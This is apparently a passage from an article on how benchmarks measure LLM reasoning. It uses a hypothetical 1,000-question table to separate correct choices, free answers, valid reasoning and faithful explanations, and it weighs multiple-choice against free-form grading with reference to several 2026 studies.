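Grading catches some post-hoc reasoning. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, an ICML 2026 paper, gave models the correct answers to questions that require several facts and asked them to explain why. The explanations frequently failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the models could answer unaided. But a grader cannot mark down a correct calculation from a model that had recalled the answer, 144. Nwadike and colleagues therefore treat validity and faithfulness as separate properties and suggest testing faithfulness by altering steps in the reasoning.

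### From 860 correct answers to a claim about reasoning

The table describes a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 four-option calculation problems with newly generated numbers, all of which can be answered without the options. Each row counts only the questions that passed that row's check and every check above it.

| Result | Questions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with the options shown first, original order | 860 | The headline score |
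| Correct choice in all four orders | 810 | The model can find the right content in the list |
| Correct free answer before seeing the options | 680 | It can produce the answer itself |
| Every step of the reasoning for that answer is valid | 600 | It can also give a sound argument |
| Wrong answer when it may not write anything first | 220 | Writing probably helped |
| Answer changes as expected when a step is altered | 180 | The explanation probably produced the answer |

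The headline score is 86 percent, but the share of questions that supports a claim about reasoning is 60 percent. With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on the 60 percent figure is about 3 points either way, not counting the judge's mistakes. If a person rereads 100 of the 600 accepted explanations and finds an error the judge missed in 8 of them, the estimate falls to about 55 percent, assuming the judge rejected no sound explanations.

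Only 18 percent of the questions support the stronger claim that the model reached its answer through the written explanation. The other 420 sound explanations are not necessarily post hoc. On 380 of those questions, the model could already answer without writing, so it may have calculated silently and then again in the text. On the remaining 40, it may have noticed the altered step and corrected it.

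Suppose the model also picks the right option on 370 questions when it sees only the options, where guessing would give 250. This casts doubt on the 860 and the 810, but not on the 680, because the model gave those free answers before it saw any options.

Designers should also report each score separately. Suppose the model produced 710 correct free answers, 30 of them on questions where it chose a wrong option in at least one order. A designer who only wants to know whether the model can solve the problems has no reason to exclude those 30.

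### What benchmarks and model reports do now

Company reports mostly cover only the first row. Nwadike and colleagues (May 2026) examined announcements, technical reports and model cards from 2024 and 2025, including the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that they consistently presented progress in reasoning as the share of correct answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for mostly treating a score on mathematics problems as equivalent to mathematical ability.

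Nwadike and colleagues would place such reports at level 0 of a scale for claims about reasoning. Level 1 reports add the model's written reasoning without testing it, and level 2 reports also state how much of that reasoning is valid. They want even level 0 reports to state the prompt, sampling settings, token limit and any tools the model could use.

Several evaluations from 2026 go further. *C³PO* (2026), which combines text with other kinds of input, dropped multiple choice because of guessing, elimination and position bias. It first checks for an exact match with the reference answer, then uses a judge model to assess whether the response has the same meaning. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, reports separate accuracies for multiple-choice, free-form and numerical questions and gives its judge an expert-written rubric. Ku's report on the law school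 test shuffled the options, varied the prompt, and switched off the thinking phase in the two models that allowed it. Switching off that phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, so most of the two models' score did not depend on it.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

A multiple-choice benchmark is cheap to grade, and anyone can repeat the grading years later with the same key. Grading that relies on a judge model may become impossible to repeat if the developer withdraws the model, though open models reduce this problem. Multiple choice also suits tasks in which the model will have to choose from a list in actual use.

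Multiple-choice questions can also rank models well. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, compared multiple-choice and free answers for 23 models. The correlation between the two formats was 0.948 for scores and 0.879 for rankings.

Chandak and colleagues found larger changes. Several open models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fell far in the ranking when they had to answer without options, while some small commercial chat models rose. *None of the Others* (2025), which replaced correct options with a "none" option, also found that the models with the highest scores on the original questions did not always lose the least accuracy.

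These findings are compatible, because a correlation across 23 models of very different ability can be high even if models with similar scores change order. Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to separate strong models from weak ones or to follow one model through training, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two models a few points apart.

Better scoring may make multiple-choice tests more informative. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried scoring schemes from education on 31 models and reports that they reward abilities that a plain count of correct answers misses. But even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't measure how many problems a model can solve without answer options, so a designer who keeps multiple choice for the full benchmark still needs to collect free-form answers and grade the reasoning on at least a random sample of the problems.
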